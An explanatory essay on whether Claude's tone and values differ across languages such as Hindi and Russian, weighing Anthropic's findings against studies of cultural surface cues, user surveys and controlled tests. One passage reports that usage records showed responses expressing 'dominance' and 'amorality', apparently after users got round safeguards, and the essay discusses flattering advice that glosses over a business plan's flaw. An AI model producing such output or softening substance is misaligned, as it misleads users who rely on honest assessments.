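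The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values that remained after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. This figure describes how much of that variation the axes can summarise, not how much of it is due to language.

Averages are also a poor guide to a single conversation. The largest gap Anthropic reports among the three models is 0.38 standard deviations, between Sonnet 4.6, which leaned towards deference, and Opus 4.7, which leaned towards caution. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one only about 61% of the time.

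Another weakness is that the labeller, according to The Decoder, was Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study. Anthropic reviewed the labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

### One business plan in Hindi and in Russian

Anthropic illustrates the finding with two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may come away with different impressions of how good it is.

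Suppose the plan is for a lunch delivery service that will make money only if half of all new customers order again every week. In Hindi, Claude might praise the idea, encourage the owner and suggest near the end that the figure is worth checking. In Russian, it might begin with the same flaw, asking what evidence supports the figure.

Whether the difference matters depends on the readers. If Hindi speakers expect criticism to come gently, they may take "worth checking" as seriously as Russian speakers take a blunt question, and both owners will fix the plan. Otherwise, the owner who asked in Hindi may borrow money based on a bad forecast. Omitting the flaw from the Hindi response would be even worse. The study cannot distinguish these outcomes because its labels record the values in a response, not the flaws it mentions or how readers understood it.

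The example is also an extrapolation. No user submitted the same plan in two languages, so the researchers compared different conversations and relied on their controls to make them similar. Even when two conversations share a task, a topic and a set of user values, one may contain a detailed forecast and the other a vague idea. Hindi speakers who write to Claude in Hindi may also differ from those who write in English.

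Anthropic says it does not know how much of the variation between languages is desirable, because conversational norms differ and it has not yet found out what speakers of each language want. A reasonable standard would be to let the tone vary but not the substance. The language does not change how realistic a forecast is, so the Hindi-speaking and Russian-speaking owners should both learn that it is doubtful, in whatever way makes that clear to them.

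### Culture, training data or surface cues

Anthropic suggests two possible causes. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or its training data may be uneven. Some languages have far more data than others, which could make training in consistent values more effective in those languages, and some may have a larger share of professional writing.

The measurement could also pick up surface cues. For example, a labeller might see warmth in a Hindi response that merely uses the normal honorifics. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem using 89,253 outputs in English, French and Chinese from 12 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok-4. The models completed sentences and wrote stories and news articles about people in 18 occupations.

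The researchers extracted cultural markers, such as "croissant", "Silicon Valley" and the Chinese for "Grandma Li", from the stories and articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each marker's relevance to English-, French- and Chinese-speaking contexts from 1 to 7. On average, it rated markers 2.4 to 4.8 points more relevant to their own language's context than to the other two. On this evidence alone, the models seem to adapt their writing to each culture.

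The researchers then trained a simple program to guess which language a marker came from:

| What the program received | Illustration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original marker | "Grandma Li" in Chinese characters | 99% |
| An English translation | Grandma Li | 72% |
| The translation with names masked | Grandma [name] | 56% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | | 33% |

The drop after translation is unsurprising, since Chinese characters reveal the language. The drop after masking is harder to interpret because the software masked places, institutions and events as well as people's names, and a story's setting in Beijing is part of its cultural content. The program still did much better than guessing. The audit therefore shows that wording and names can make a model look more culturally adapted than it is, but it does not show that the adaptation is only superficial.

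It also provides little evidence about tone or advice. Only 6.6% of the stories and articles contained a marker that the researchers counted, and the program received each marker on its own. People don't always agree about what is cultural, either. Native speakers' ratings of the markers' relevance agreed only modestly with one another (0.38, corrected for chance), and less with Claude's (0.28). In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities marked culturally relevant passages in 199 AI-generated stories, and only 17% of the distinct passages were marked by more than one person.

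In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice, based on topics in real chats but with nothing to indicate a culture. They put these to five small and medium-sized open models in six languages and translated the answers into English. An LLM judge still linked most answers to the culture associated with the original language. But the researchers did not mask names, and the judge had to choose one of six cultures, with no option for "none of these", so a mention of rupees could have been enough for it to label an answer Indian.

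Their results on quality are more troubling. The judge scored answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the judge was simply biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some answers between Hindi and English. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, which suggests that the original Hindi answers had worse content. Uneven training data is a likely explanation. If the same happened with a stronger model, someone asking about the lunch business in Hindi would get a weaker analysis as well as a kinder one.

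Even real cultural differences in a model's responses may reflect a people's reputation more than their actual values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with World Values Survey answers, on a scale where higher scores are more individualist. The models' advice was 1.85 points too individualist for Nigeria, which scored 1.94 in the survey, but 0.43 points too collectivist for Japan, which scored 4.07. All three models erred towards collectivism for Japan, which the study attributes to training text containing old stereotypes of Japanese society as hierarchical and group-minded. Similar stereotypes could explain some of Claude's warmth in Hindi.

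The tests in earlier sections also gave mixed results for prompting in the local language. It helped models with Persian taarof and slightly improved their estimates of everyday norms, but it shifted their answers about values in ways that poorly matched the values of real countries.

Surface cues probably explain some of the warmth that Anthropic measured, but probably not all of it, because the difference between challenging an assumption and praising an idea should be visible in any language. To tell whether conversational norms or uneven data is the better explanation, Anthropic will need evidence it does not yet have, including evidence about what it trained Claude on in each language.

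### What users report

Conversation records rarely show whether a response offended someone, so researchers also ask users. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) surveyed 81 people from more than 22 countries, 63% of whom said that an AI had violated their cultural norms at least once. Among those whose primary language was not English, 89.5% switched to another language, mostly English, when using AI, mainly because they expected better and more accurate answers.

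These percentages represent about 51 and 60 people. Cohere recruited volunteers through social media and research communities, where people who care about the subject are more likely to respond. Half of the participants worked in technology or engineering. Cohere develops multilingual models, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. It didn't ask participants which models they meant, so the results cannot show whether newer models do better.

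The questions also make the results hard to interpret. "At least once" is a low threshold for participants, most of whom use AI every day. Cohere reports that 67% expressed "moderate to strong agreement" that AI would marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes, but this includes everyone who chose 3, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5. And participants used "cultural norms" loosely. A German complained that AI "messes up formality", which is a failure of linguistic convention, while a Korean found some responses too generic or Western-centric, though such responses need not break any norm.

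One participant asked an assistant in Kajkavian, a Croatian variety, whether tram eleven was running and could not get an answer, but could ask in English about a Toronto line by any of its nicknames. Another asked in English what a wedding costs and got an estimate that bore no relation to prices in Egypt.

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Korean, where a model's friendly "Good question!" can be grammatical but sound awkward because it follows English conversational habits. Examples like this suggest what to test for, but they don't show how common such failures are.

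Larger surveys ask about other things. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey for Google of 5,629 people in 13 countries, conducted between September 2024 and January 2025, on how AI should depict their cultures and whether any aspects should be off limits. When asked which three parts of their identity mattered most to their culture, 48% of participants included religion or tradition and 36% included nationality. The share who included ethnicity or tribe ranged from 12% in Italy to 74% in Indonesia. An assistant that adapts only to a user's country could therefore miss what many users consider most important.

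The researchers describe the sample as nationally representative, but it included nobody over 34 in Nigeria and nobody over 54 in Japan. The survey also does not show how often assistants offend people.

The evidence on switching languages is also mixed. *Lost In Translation?* (Fleischmann and Graupner, 2026) surveyed 502 students around the world and found that language proficiency and nationality predicted how often they used language models. This fits Cohere's concern that people who are less comfortable in English benefit less.

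In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), students in Curaçao and Aruba, who use four languages in daily life, talked with a chatbot that opened in English. They knew they could reply in another language but seldom did. People tend to adopt the language of whoever they are talking to, and the students may also have expected the chatbot to be better at English. The study could not separate these explanations. A developer who saw only the transcripts might wrongly conclude that the students preferred English, when their choice was partly due to the chatbot's first message.

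Language switching also complicates Anthropic's comparison. If many Hindi speakers write to Claude in English, the Hindi conversations come from the people or occasions for which English is unsuitable. The English conversations come from all over the world, so Claude's rigour in English may not be an adaptation to Americans or Britons.

### Records of use and controlled tests

Records of use can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In *Values in the wild*, Anthropic found small clusters of responses that expressed "dominance" and "amorality", which it had trained Claude to avoid, probably because users had found ways around Claude's safeguards. Records also show how a model behaves in the tasks people give it, which can differ greatly from how it behaves in a test. In the audit by Feng and colleagues, models showed strong gender stereotypes in English when they had to complete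 a sentence such as "The nurse is" with one word from a list. The stereotypes were weaker in stories and almost absent from news articles.

Only a controlled test can change one factor and hold the rest constant. Miao and colleagues, for example, translated 63 conversations about prices from English into Korean, French or Portuguese and gave them to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model could easily infer the user's background from the language, and it applied that background much better than it did in English. It still assumed US dollars 29% of the time when the conversation contained no other cues, and 5% of the time when there were other cues. Because the researchers had changed only the language, they could attribute the improvement to it. A developer can also run a test before releasing a model, whereas records of use exist only once people have used it, and they leave out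 anyone who has given up on the assistant.

Outsiders can check a published test more easily than a company's records. Public alternatives to those records are limited, and *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* describes two of the best known. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from 2023 in more than 150 languages, but it doesn't record users' countries, so a researcher cannot tell Mexicans from Spaniards. Oh and colleagues warn that such data overwhelmingly reflect use in the United States and other Western countries. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* described a pilot with three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

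The business plan example shows how researchers could combine records and tests. Based on the records, Hindi and Russian already seem worth comparing. Researchers could submit identical plans in both languages, ask bilingual reviewers to list the flaws each response mentions, and ask Hindi and Russian readers whether they would invest. They would also need to ask users which response they would have preferred. Anthropic has suggested interviewing users about how differences in Claude's values affect them, and it has the means to do so on a large scale. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, its AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears.
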